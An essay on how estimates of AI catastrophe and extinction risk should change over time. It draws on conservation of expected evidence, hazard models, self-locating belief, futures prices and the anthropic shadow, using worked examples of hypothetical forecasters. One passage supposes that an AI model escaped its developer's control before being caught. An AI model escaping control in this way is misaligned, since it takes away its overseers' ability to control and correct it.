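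Thorstad points out that the multiplication works only for cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. If every century has the same risk, that risk must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives 1.8.) Many of the researchers who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, around 100,000 times as high. A reduction in cumulative risk that sounds trivial could therefore require a very large reduction in the risk per century. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to make this century safer but can do little about the risk a million centuries from now.

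The effect on practical estimates can be large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would, in the most favourable case, save a year of human life for every 12.5 cents. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, at which humanity lasts only about five centuries on average, and got $50 per year of life. The cost rose to $250 if the spending lowered the risk only in this century rather than in every century to come.

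Thorstad is right that the kind of risk has to match the number of lives it is multiplied by. But the conclusion about gigantic reductions also assumes that the risk is the same in every century. *There's a typo in the title of this post*, an online response to the paper, makes roughly this complaint, arguing that Thorstad disputes empirical assumptions about how risk changes over time rather than finding errors in moral mathematics.

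On Clara's schedule, for example, humanity has an 85.8% chance of getting past 2031 and faces no AI risk after that. Leaving other dangers aside, its chance of surviving a billion years is also 85.8%. Lowering the risk in 2027 by only slightly more than 10⁻⁸ would raise that chance by 10⁻⁸. All the risk lies within the next few years, so the objection about distant centuries doesn't apply either.

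*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar case against constant rates. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Compounded, this gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts the century figure as plausible but rejects the 10,000-year figure as much too low, partly because humanity would not face the danger of superintelligence afresh every year. Superintelligence may be impossible to build, or people may build it and survive, and in either case that danger could be over for good.

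Uncertainty about the rate is another reason to be careful with long spans. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. For someone who finds annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the right method is to average the two survival probabilities, which gives an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct, because the chance of survival at the higher rate is less than 0.01%. Averaging the rates instead, to 0.055% a year, gives a survival chance of only 0.4%.

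None of this proves that the risk will fall. Thorstad's paper mostly sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis that the danger is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model offers a reason to believe the hypothesis, but they quote Thorstad's complaint, made in other work, that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. The dispute over the value of reducing risk is therefore largely about how the hazard will change after the next century, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

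### How much the shape of the hazard matters

Sepulveda-Jimenez tried to measure how much this choice affects estimates of the probability that human civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The study compared three models of the hazard: a temporary time of perils, random movement between safer and more dangerous conditions, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technology and governance develop. It adjusted the models using forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise.

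The median probability of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49%, almost entirely because of the choice of model structure. That spread was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

The exact range depends on that study's starting assumptions, and "unrecoverable collapse" covers much more than AI. But Clara's schedule illustrates the general finding over a much shorter horizon than 1,000 years. Three forecasters might agree on a 14.2% risk by the end of 2031 but disagree about later years. Clara expects no risk after 2031, so her cumulative risk by the end of 2050 is still 14.2%. A second forecaster expects a constant 3% a year and gets 52% by the end of 2050. The third starts with Clara's schedule but thinks the annual risk will keep rising by one percentage point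 a year, to 24% in 2050, and gets 96%.

We couldn't tell from records of the years up to 2031 which of them is right about 2050. Even if all three had the correct total for the first five years, their figures for the next nineteen would depend on how they expect the danger to change once AI systems are far more capable, and on whether they expect people to have learned to control those systems by then.

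## Which risk statements the rule covers

In January 2027, Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at 1%. She knows that in January 2031, if there has been no catastrophe and nothing has surprised her, she will put the chance of a catastrophe this year at 5%. The 1% is about 2027 and the 5% is about 2031, which answers Ana's critic, who would ask why Clara doesn't say 5% already.

Clara's credence in a fixed proposition, "A catastrophe happens in 2031", satisfies conservation of expected evidence. On her schedule, the chance of no catastrophe from 2027 to 2030 is 90.3%, and the chance of one in 2031 is then 5%, so her credence today is 4.52%. If 2027 is quiet, fewer risky years remain before 2031, and her credence rises to 4.563%. If the catastrophe comes in 2027, it can't also come in 2031, and her credence drops to zero. Her expected credence after 2027 is therefore 0.99 ×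 4.563% + 0.01 × 0 = 4.52%, the same as her credence today.

The same check works for any other named year.

| Claim | January 2027 | January 2028, after a quiet year (99% likely) | January 2028, after a catastrophe (1% likely) | Average for January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe happens in 2027 | 1% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| A catastrophe happens in 2028 | 1.98% | 2% | 0% | 1.98% |
| A catastrophe happens in 2031 | 4.52% | 4.56% | 0% | 4.52% |
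| A catastrophe happens this year | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1.98% |

The last row is the only one where today's figure, 1%, differs from the average for next January, 1.98%. This doesn't break the rule, because the first figure is Clara's opinion about 2027 and the others are her opinion about 2028. Her opinion about each year has its own row, where it obeys the rule.

When it isn't obvious which kind of claim someone is making, a simple test is to ask what their words would refer to if they repeated them a few years later.

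| Claim | What it refers to in January 2027 | What it refers to in January 2031 | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe happens by the end of 2050 | Any time up to the end of 2050 | Any time up to the end of 2050 | Yes |
| A catastrophe happens within ten years | The years 2027 to 2036 | The years 2031 to 2040 | No |
| The most capable AI system could escape human control | The best system of early 2027 | The best system of early 2031 | No |
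| The first AI system to run a laboratory unsupervised causes a catastrophe | That system, whenever it arrives | That system, whenever it arrives | Yes |

The third claim is easy to misjudge because it doesn't mention a time. "Current models", "the frontier" and "the next generation" work the same way. The fourth claim is fixed even though nobody knows the date of the event, because the description refers to the same system whenever anyone uses it.

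### Beliefs about what time it is

Philosophers call a belief about who you are, where you are or what time it is *self-locating*. "It is now 2027" is self-locating, and "A catastrophe happens this year" is partly so, because the year it refers to depends on the current date. Conditioning and van Fraassen's Reflection principle both go wrong with such beliefs. On Sunday, you are certain that tomorrow you will be certain of the sentence "Today is Monday". If Reflection applied to that sentence, you would have to believe on Sunday that today is Monday. Ana's critic makes the same mistake over a longer period.

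*The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) gives an example in which conditioning breaks down. Olga wakes up to a clock blinking "6 a.m.". The blinking means that the clock reset itself during the night, but she is sure that it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock blinks "2 p.m.". Under conditioning, her credence that it is now afternoon should equal her earlier credence that it is now afternoon given that the clock now reads 2 p.m. But when she first woke she was certain that the clock did not read 2 p.m., and a credence conditional on a claim with probability zero is undefined. Conditioning suits claims that stay true once they are true, but "The clock now reads 2 p.m." is true only at certain times.

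Titelbaum's repair is to replace "now" with a description that means the same thing at both times. As she falls asleep, Olga can ask how likely it is to be afternoon at her second awakening if the clock reads 2 p.m. then. She should give the same answer when she wakes, sees that the clock reads 2 p.m., and asks whether it is afternoon now. Clara can do the same with calendar dates. In January 2027, she estimates a 2% chance of a catastrophe in 2028 if 2027 is quiet. In January 2028, after a quiet year, she gives the same 2% to "A catastrophe happens this year".

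The repair also explains why a quiet year counts as evidence, even though Clara may seem to have learned only the date. In another of Titelbaum's examples, a passenger on a long flight learns that it is 6 p.m. and so learns that the plane lands after 6 p.m., which is a fact about the flight and not only about the passenger's place in time. Likewise, if Clara is still around to learn that it is January 2028, she learns that the catastrophe didn't come in 2027. This is ordinary evidence about the world, and it slightly raises her credence in a catastrophe in 2031.

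Titelbaum's repair is harder to apply when people lose track of time, because it needs a fixed description that the person is certain applies to the present moment. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses five thought experiments that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius raised as problems for conditioning and Reflection. One of them is roughly as follows. A prisoner is in a cell without a clock. A coin toss has decided whether he will live, and a guard will switch off his light at midnight if he is to be spared and leave it on otherwise. At 6 p.m. he gives himself a 50% chance of being spared. By 11.30 he has lost track of the time and thinks, say, that there is a 40% chance that midnight has passed. The light is still on, which would be less likely if he were to be spared, so his credence in being spared falls to 37.5%.

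The prisoner could have predicted this at 6 p.m., because the light is sure to be on at 11.30 whichever way the coin fell. So his credence in a *fixed* proposition falls predictably, even though he reasons correctly and nobody has drugged him. He would still be making a mistake if he adopted the 37.5% at 6 p.m., when he knows what time it is. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that such cases require no departure from conditioning. It treats a person as a series of momentary selves, each of which learns from its connection to the one before. If one self knows that it is 12 o'clock, the self one second later can rule out every time except one second past 12.

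Schwarz's *Belief update* instead changes the updating rule itself. As time passes, a belief that it is Sunday should turn into a belief that it is Monday. Schwarz therefore splits updating into two steps. The first shifts all old credences forward to the next moment at which the person learns something, and the second conditions on what they learn. For Clara, the shift turns her 1.98% credence in "A catastrophe happens next year" into a 1.98% credence in "A catastrophe happens this year". She then learns that 2027 was quiet and divides by 0.99, which gives 2%.

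Philosophers who accept a shift disagree about what should determine its size. Some think that people should judge how much time seems to have passed and then shift their old credences by that amount. Schwarz argues against this with the case of a patient who is about to go into a coma. She is 90% sure that doctors will wake her after a week and 10% sure that they will wake her after a day. She also knows that the coma will feel like a day or two however long it lasts. On waking, she should ignore the feeling and stay 90% sure that a week has passed. But suppose that, if she relied on her sense of time alone, she would be 90% sure that one day had passed and only 1% sure that a week had. If she uses those probabilities to shift her old credences and then conditions on being awake, she ends up about 91% sure that she slept for a day. Schwarz's version gets the case right because the patient's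 earlier opinion about how long the coma would last determines the shift. Spohn's *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* does give the inner sense of time a role, with two rules for how it changes probabilities.

Philosophers also disagree about a deeper question, whether rationality links earlier and later beliefs at all. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that he and the philosopher Chris Meacham arrived at the same replacement for conditioning, but he doubts that they have convinced anyone. He thinks most philosophers hold that people should fit their beliefs to the evidence they have now, and that past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. This view is attractive because it is hard to see why a belief you formed for bad reasons last year should constrain what you believe today. Schwarz replies that if your present evidence is just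 your current sensory experience, you would have to give up most of your beliefs about the room whenever you closed your eyes. His opponents must therefore mean something broader by "evidence", and he complains that they rarely explain what.

Schwarz also defends the two-step rule formally. In *Changing minds in a changing world*, he shows that well-known arguments for conditioning support the rule once beliefs about one's own location are included. One is the betting argument, which says that under idealised conditions a bookmaker can't exploit people who follow the rule. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, his more recent defence, argues that people whose evidence about their own position gets worse over time should keep the beliefs that their better, earlier evidence supported.

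Philosophers also disagree about whether purely self-locating information can ever justify changing a belief about the rest of the world. Titelbaum uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to argue that it can. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and in the second case they erase her memory of the first awakening. Titelbaum concludes that when she wakes without knowing which day it is, she should become less confident that the coin landed heads. Others think she has learned nothing that bears on the coin.

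None of these disputes should change Clara's numbers, as long as she knows what year it is. Titelbaum's method and Schwarz's both give her 2% for "this year" in January 2028. Someone who looks only at present evidence would also say 2%, if the evidence supports her schedule. Nobody in the debate thinks she should carry over the 1% from the year before just because she would express both credences in the same words.

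### Spot wheat and futures

Economists met the same problem in commodity markets. The *spot price* of wheat is the price for delivery now. A *futures contract* fixes a price today for delivery on a named later date. Paul Samuelson's 1965 paper *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* showed that a futures price can be unpredictable even if the spot price is predictable. In his example, the spot price of wheat generally rises from the July harvest to the following spring, presumably because of storage costs, and falls again in June (quoted in Aragon, Mehra and Wahal, 2018, *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*).

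Suppose a tonne of wheat costs £200 in July and storing it costs £4 a month. Traders then expect a spot price of about £232 in March. They can't expect to profit from the predictable £32 rise, because storing the wheat until March costs £32. But a contract for delivery in March should already cost £232 in July. If traders expected the contract to reach £240 by December, they would buy it now and push its price up until they no longer expected a profit. The contract's price can still change. If there is a one-in-three chance of a drought that would add £20 and a two-in-three chance of good weather that would take off £10, the average remains £232.

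"The risk this year" is like the spot price of wheat, and "A catastrophe happens in 2031" is like a March wheat contract. Ana's critic reasons like a trader who says that wheat will cost more in March, so buyers in July should pay the March price for immediate delivery.

Samuelson's result depends on strong assumptions. According to Delcey's *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Samuelson assumes that future spot prices follow a known probability distribution and that traders use it. Competition among traders then keeps the futures price equal to the expected spot price on the delivery date, after discounting. At delivery the two prices must be equal, or anyone could make a certain profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. The law of iterated expectations then implies that the futures price is a martingale. Samuelson also covers a slightly more general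 case where the price grows at a constant average rate, and warns that deduction alone can't show whether real markets behave this way.

Aragon and colleagues tested the idea on the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect American shares to be over the next 30 days. The VIX is a useful comparison because its 30-day window moves forward with the calendar, whereas a VIX futures contract concerns the level of the index on one date. The index is also partly predictable, since it tends to fall back after a spike. Like the risk of 2031, the index can't be bought and stored as wheat can, so no trade directly ties its current level to the futures price. Using data from 2004 to 2017, they found that the level of the index did not predict changes in futures prices over the next day, week or month. They found the same for a European volatility index.

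But VIX futures lost money predictably, at an average of 4.9% a month. Aragon and colleagues attribute this to a risk premium. Investors use the contracts as insurance against market turmoil and pay more than the expected value for them, so the price tends to fall as delivery approaches. Samuelson's simple result therefore holds only if traders don't mind risk. Later economists showed that when traders do mind it, the martingale is the price weighted by how much an extra pound would be worth to them in each outcome.

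A credence includes no insurance premium, so Clara doesn't have that excuse if she expects her credence in a catastrophe in 2031 to drift.

### Forecasting the risk of a later year

The rule also constrains forecasts of annual risk. Clara's 5% for 2031 is a conditional estimate, the probability of a catastrophe in 2031 if none happens before. That is a stable target, and she can ask what figure she expects to give for it when she gets there. Write C for a catastrophe in 2031, S for no catastrophe before 2031, and E₁, E₂ and so on for the different things she might learn by January 2031. The equation for conservation of expected evidence still holds if we assume S throughout:

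P(C | S) = P(C | S and E₁) × P(E₁ | S) + P(C | S and E₂) × P(E₂ | S) + …

The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the average of the figures she might state at the start of 2031, counting only the futures in which she is there to state one.

Suppose Clara expects to know by 2031 whether developers have a reliable way of overseeing AI systems. If the world reaches 2031, she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. She would put that year's risk at 2% with reliable oversight and 9.5% without it. The average is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 9.5% = 5%, so her forecast is consistent. But if she expects to say 5% with reliable oversight and 15% without it, the average is 9%, and her schedule should already give 9% for 2031. The critic would then be right to tell her to change her number now, and her cumulative risk for the five years would rise from 14.2% to 17.8%.

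The words "if the world reaches 2031" matter because dangerous worlds are less likely to get that far. Suppose Emil thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, he is sure that the world will reach 2031 and puts that year's risk at 1%. If it is hard, he gives the world only a 60% chance of getting there and puts the risk in 2031 at 10%. Among the futures that reach 2031, 62.5% have AI that is easy to control, so his forecast should be 4.4%, rather than the 5.5% given by a simple average of 1% and 10%.

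### Growth has to be in the cumulative figure

A cumulative risk estimate has to include any growth in annual risk that the forecaster expects over the years it covers. Suppose a forecaster is sure that, if the world reaches 2035, the annual risk will be 10% in every year from 2035 to 2044. She can't also put the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2044 at 5%, because ten years at 10% imply a cumulative risk of 65%, and any risk before 2035 adds to it. To keep her 5%, she would have to believe that the annual risk in that decade will average no more than about 0.5%.

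Most people are less certain about the future than that, but they can do a similar check. Their cumulative figure must be at least 65% of the probability they give to the world reaching 2035 and then facing ten years of 10% annual risk. Someone whose cumulative figure is 5% can therefore give such a decade a probability of at most 7.7%. Someone who thinks such a decade is more likely than not should have a cumulative figure above 32%, even if they expect no risk otherwise.

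People can easily break this constraint without noticing. Someone might base their long-run figure on the systems they use today, which don't seem likely to kill anyone, and their forecast of rising risk on the systems of the 2030s. Each number might sound sensible separately.

Ana could easily make this mistake. Suppose that, besides her 0.1% for 2026 and 1% for 2030, she gives 5% to a catastrophe by the end of 2050. If the annual risk stays at 1% from 2030 through 2034, those five years and 2026 already bring the cumulative risk to 5.0%, without counting 2027 to 2029. To keep her 5%, she would have to believe that there is no risk from 2035 through 2050. She might have a reason to believe that, for instance if she thinks people will have learned to control advanced AI by then. But if she expects the annual risk to stay at 1% through 2050, the years 2030 to 2050 alone give 19%, and the critic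 can fairly say that her 5% leaves out the systems she already expects in the 2030s.

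## How estimates move when nothing happens

Clara drew up her schedule in January 2027. In it, the annual risk rises from 1% to 5% over five years and then falls to zero. Suppose no catastrophe happens in those five years and she learns nothing else relevant. Every January she gives three estimates.

| January | Risk this year | Risk within two years | Risk by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
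| 2028 | 2% | 4.9% | 13.3% |
| 2029 | 3% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| 2030 | 4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 2031 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Her two-year figure is a *rolling-window estimate*, because the period it covers moves forward with the calendar. Her figure for the end of 2031 is a *fixed-deadline estimate*, and the period it covers gets shorter every year. Between 2027 and 2030 the two-year estimate almost triples, while the estimate for the end of 2031 falls by more than a third. Clara hasn't changed her mind, since every figure in the table follows from the annual risks she wrote down at the start. But a journalist who asked her only about the next two years would report that she was growing alarmed, and one who asked only about 2031 would report that she was calming down.

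In January 2030 the two estimates are equal because both cover 2030 and 2031. A year later the two-year window includes 2032, when Clara expects no risk, so the rolling estimate drops too.

### Surviving can only lower a fixed-deadline estimate

The fall in the last column doesn't depend on Clara's particular numbers. Write F(t) for the probability, as someone sees it today, that the catastrophe happens by date t, and let D be a later deadline. If t arrives and nothing has happened, the probability for the deadline changes from F(D) to:

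(F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The top is the chance that the catastrophe comes after t but no later than D, and the bottom is the chance of reaching t at all. Subtracting the new estimate from the old one gives the size of the fall:

Fall = F(t) × (1 − F(D)) / (1 − F(t))

None of these quantities can be negative, so the estimate can't rise. It stays level only if there was no risk before t, or if the catastrophe was certain to happen by D. In Clara's first year, her estimate falls by 0.01 × 0.858 / 0.99, or 0.9 percentage points, from 14.2% to 13.3%.

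This result holds even if the hazard grows quickly, because F(D) already includes the later, more dangerous years. When an early year passes without the event, a forecaster can only remove that year from the ones in which the event could happen.

So if Clara says 16% in January 2028, the quiet year can't be the reason. Survival alone would have taken her to 13.3%, so something else must explain the other 2.7 points. Perhaps she learned during 2027 that a model had escaped its developer's control before someone caught it, or that a government had dropped its safety rules. Otherwise, she is correcting a mistake in her earlier estimate of 14.2%.

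An estimate that doesn't move can need explaining too. If Clara still gives 14.2% in January 2030, she is putting the risk she originally spread over five years into the remaining two. That requires an annual risk of about 7.4%, but she had originally assumed 4% and 5% for those years. The effect is much weaker with a distant deadline. Someone who gives 10% to a catastrophe by the end of 2100, at a constant hazard, should lower their estimate by only 0.13 percentage points after a quiet 2027, and almost any significant news about AI could outweigh that.

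### Estimates that update themselves

Forecasters can work out in advance how an estimate will move if no news arrives. The resulting *conditional prediction curve* gives the probability they should hold on each later date if all they have learned since today is that the question is still open.

In mid-2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy would meet for peace talks before 2023. If the hazard is constant, the chance of no meeting in the remaining time is 0.8 raised to the fraction of the period left. With half the period left, that is 0.8^0.5, or 89%. A forecaster who had ignored the news since June should therefore have given a meeting an 11% chance at the end of September and less than 4% at the start of December. A website that combines forecasts can use the same formula to update old forecasts, instead of averaging an old 20% with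 someone else's recent 5%.

If the hazard rises over time, the estimate stays high for longer and drops late. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2022 gives 5% to India having at least 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. The Federation of American Scientists had put the number at 160 in May 2021, and the stockpile grows gradually, so India is more likely to reach 200 late in the year than early. If the hazard grows with the square of the time elapsed, the forecaster should still be at 4.4% in the middle of 2023, compared with 2.5% under a constant hazard. Clara's estimate also falls slowly at first, losing less than a point in 2027 and almost four in 2030. People who expect AI risk to grow quickly should therefore lower their estimates only slightly after the first few quiet years.

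These curves fall because the question has a deadline. For a question about what will happen on a set day, such as whether a party will win a majority in next June's election, the curve is flat because the passing of time is not evidence of how people will vote.

The probability that one event will come before another can follow a curve of any shape while neither happens. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that an AI catastrophe will happen before people learn to control advanced AI. For the coming year, she gives a 50% chance that they learn to control it and a 1% chance of catastrophe. If neither happens, she expects progress to stall, with a 1% chance of each in every later year. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1% plus half of the remaining 49%, or 25.5%. If the year passes with neither, her estimate rises to 50% because people failed to learn to control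 AI that year. If she had learned only that there was no catastrophe, her estimate would have fallen slightly, to 24.7%.

### How much an estimate should move in a week

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers someone whose p(doom) starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. On average this takes 2,500 moves. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the person changes their estimate four or five times a week.

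The figure of 2,500 comes from squaring the changes in an estimate. An estimate that starts at 50% will have moved by 0.5, up or down, by the time the truth is known, and the square of that is 0.25. For anyone who obeys conservation of expected evidence, the squares of all the separate moves add up, on average, to the same 0.25. A one-point move adds 0.01², or 0.0001, so it takes 2,500 of them to reach 0.25, but only 25 moves of ten points. A commenter whose own estimate often shifted by five points every one to three weeks calculated that a total of 0.25 allowed about 100 such shifts in ten years, which is less than one a month, and concluded that the estimate was moving too much.

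A forum user called Lawrence objected that the result depends on when the evidence arrives. Someone who is also at 50% might spread the risk evenly over the next ten years, expecting none afterwards and no warning. Their estimate would fall by only about 0.096 points in an average quiet week (50 points divided by 520 weeks). It would change by more than a point in a week only if the catastrophe happened, which they consider 50% likely.

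The survival formula shows how the weekly falls in the estimate grow. Each fall is roughly that week's risk multiplied by the current chance of escaping altogether. At first, the week's risk is 0.096% and the chance of escape is 50%, so the estimate falls by 0.048 percentage points. By the last week, the risk has doubled to 0.19% because half the possible futures have been ruled out. The chance of escape is then close to 100%, so the estimate falls by 0.19 points. After five quiet years, the estimate is 33%.

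Kwa's forecaster and Lawrence's start with the same credence and the same budget, and both obey the rule. Kwa's uses up the budget in thousands of small moves, while Lawrence's uses very little of it unless the catastrophe comes, and then nearly all of it in one week. Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that a forecaster should change their estimate by one point in most weeks under some reasonable models but not others, and that evidence hardly ever arrives as late as in Lawrence's example, at least for someone clever enough to notice it. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments make many small updates, and rounding their estimates makes their near-term forecasts less accurate. Kwa and Lawrence still advise against aiming for one-point updates, because people forecast better by thinking about the problem than by counting their updates.

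With AI, some evidence does arrive early. A company publishes test results for a new model, the public can use it some weeks later, and safety researchers spend months finding out whether they can supervise it. A fixed-deadline estimate updated on such news will probably drift down a little in most weeks and occasionally jump up or down by much more.

### When the hazard is unknown

Unlike Clara, real forecasters are uncertain about the annual risk, so a quiet year gives them evidence about it as well as shortening the time left. Frida thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe every year and that it carries none, so she puts the annual risk at 5%. The chance of a quiet year is 90% if AI is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless. After one quiet year, her credence that AI is dangerous should fall to 0.9 / 1.9, or 47.4%, and her estimate of the annual risk to 4.74%. After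 ten quiet years her estimate should be 2.6%, and after twenty, 1.1%.

Frida's rolling estimates, unlike Clara's, fall along with the fixed ones. Her estimate of the risk over the next ten years falls from 32.6% today to 30.9% after one quiet year, although the window is still ten years long.

Most people who worry about AI expect the systems to become more dangerous, which pushes their estimate of the annual risk up. They are also unsure how dangerous the systems are, so every quiet year pushes the estimate down. For Frida's estimate to stay at 5% after one quiet year, the risk in the dangerous world would have to grow from 10% to about 10.6%. If it grows more than that, her estimate rises even though she now thinks she is less likely to be in the dangerous world.

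Quiet years can also include near misses. Suppose someone starts out thinking that one year in ten is dangerous and that a dangerous year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, which makes the annual risk 5%. A simple way to update is to treat those guesses as past records (one dangerous year in ten, one catastrophe in two dangerous years) and add the real years to them. If ten years pass without danger, the chance of a dangerous year drops to 1 in 20 and the annual risk to 2.5%. If five of the ten years were near misses, the chance of a dangerous year rises to 6 in 20, but the chance that such a year ends in catastrophe drops to 1 in 7, so the annual risk is 4.3%.

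Near misses are therefore worse news than calm, but in this example the estimated annual risk is still lower after five of them than it was at the start. The more near misses people survive, the less close to disaster those events probably were.

### Rises that a forecaster can see coming

An estimate with a fixed deadline can also be likely to rise, like Ben's, which will probably go from 42% to 50%. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, thought of two everyday examples.

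You are in a boat on a river and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign after a mile that tells you so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, and otherwise you will survive it. Your credence that you will die is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. But there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign at the one-mile mark and your credence will rise to 10%, though a mile later you will probably be safe.

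The other example is a car trip planned for 3 p.m., with a 10% chance that it falls through. If the drive has a 0.1% chance of ending in an accident, your credence in an accident today should be 0.09% in the morning and 0.1% as you set off. It then shrinks with every mile you drive safely.

Neither example breaks the survival inequality. You face no risk of an accident before the car leaves, and the estimate rises because you learn that the trip is going ahead. Likewise, the missing sign is evidence about the river. News that you expect with 80% probability can raise a credence by at most a quarter of its previous value, and the rise in the river example is exactly that large.

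Someone who is fairly relaxed about AI might be 80% sure that developers will build superhuman AI by 2045, and think that it would then have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. Their estimate of the risk today is therefore 4%. As the research keeps succeeding, they should expect that estimate to rise towards 5%. They should expect it to fall again once the new systems have been running safely for a while, but they shouldn't expect it to reach 30%.

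The predicted rise also depends on the decisive evidence arriving late. On the river, you find out whether there is a waterfall before you find out how big it is. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of hearing a big waterfall from the one-mile mark. If you then see no sign and hear nothing, your credence in dying falls to 5.3%, because the silence lowers it more than the missing sign raises it. If the chance of hearing a big waterfall is above about 22%, the most likely change in your credence at the one-mile mark is a fall.

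How estimates of AI risk should move depends on whether a system that was going to cause a catastrophe would first show signs of it in safety tests or smaller accidents. If it probably would, a sceptic should expect to worry less as systems improve and behave well. If it wouldn't, good behaviour shouldn't reassure anyone, and rising worry is easier to defend. But people who hold this second view would repeat the inquisitors' mistake if they counted accidents as confirmation of the danger.

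### Futures with nobody left to update

If the catastrophe Clara has in mind is human extinction, the rule's average includes futures with nobody in them, just as Ana's included futures in which she had died. Clara's 14.2% combines an average of only 13.3% across the 99% of futures that have people in them in January 2028 with 100% in the other 1%.

This remains true if Clara learns a great deal in 2027. In some surviving futures she will have seen frightening things and her estimate will be 25%, while in others it will be 5%. If she reasons well, those estimates must still average 13.3%. So survivors' fixed-deadline estimates are lower, on average, than their starting estimates, even with perfect judgment.

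So nobody can fairly check forecasts of human extinction in hindsight, because nobody would be left to discover that a forecast had been too optimistic. Anyone who looks up Clara's record in 2032 will find that she gave 14.2% to something that didn't happen, and they would find the same if the true risk had been 60%.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

Frida's fall from 5% to 4.74% assumes that a quiet year is evidence of a low hazard. Some people deny this for catastrophes that would kill everyone. They argue that nobody could find such a catastrophe in their own past, so not finding one is no evidence of a low hazard. Jessica Taylor, who rejects the argument, illustrates it with the Cold War in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*: nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others. If the argument is right, Frida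 should stay at 5% however many quiet years she lives through.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the idea its name. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from geological records. In its example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets that go through one such period, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. So only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their records, which understates the true 50% chance by a factor of 5.5.

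The factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues therefore recommend "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that nobody could survive. They apply this to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that particle accelerators couldn't destroy the Earth because stronger natural collisions hadn't done so in 4.5 billion years. They reply that if one had, nobody would be here to make the argument.

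Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If the true risk is 50%, survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their records. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find few eruptions probably face that risk, because a planet with a 50% risk rarely has survivors for long. Its chance of getting through ten periods is 0.25%, compared with 43% for a planet with a risk of one in eleven. According to Thomas, long survival is evidence for a low rate, and the record, *given* survival, is evidence for a higher rate than it shows. The two effects cancel, so the frequency in the record is a fair guide to the true rate. Thomas compares the mistake to trusting a medical test without asking how likely the disease was to begin with.

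Defenders of the anthropic shadow often compare history to a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only big fish in it learns nothing about the small ones. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has such big holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, the existence of people who can read the geological record is evidence, and those who treat it as given are ignoring that evidence.

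Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth can harm her. She learns from the Earth's record that life there has lasted a long time, and nobody would object if she concluded that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts about eruptions. Only Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, but it is hard to see why that should change what their shared facts are evidence for. In one online argument, a believer in the shadow accepted that a friend watching from a safe distance should become less worried about a box that might explode, but held that the person standing next to it should not, even if the friend tells them to. That position is consistent, but it requires two people with the same evidence to disagree permanently about how dangerous the box is.

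Conservation of expected evidence also counts against the anthropic shadow. If Frida keeps her credence in the dangerous world at 50% after a quiet year, her expected credence is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%, which is above the 50% she started with. She could avoid this by not counting the futures in which she is dead, but then she would be using a different rule from the one she applies to everything else, and from the one Jill uses.

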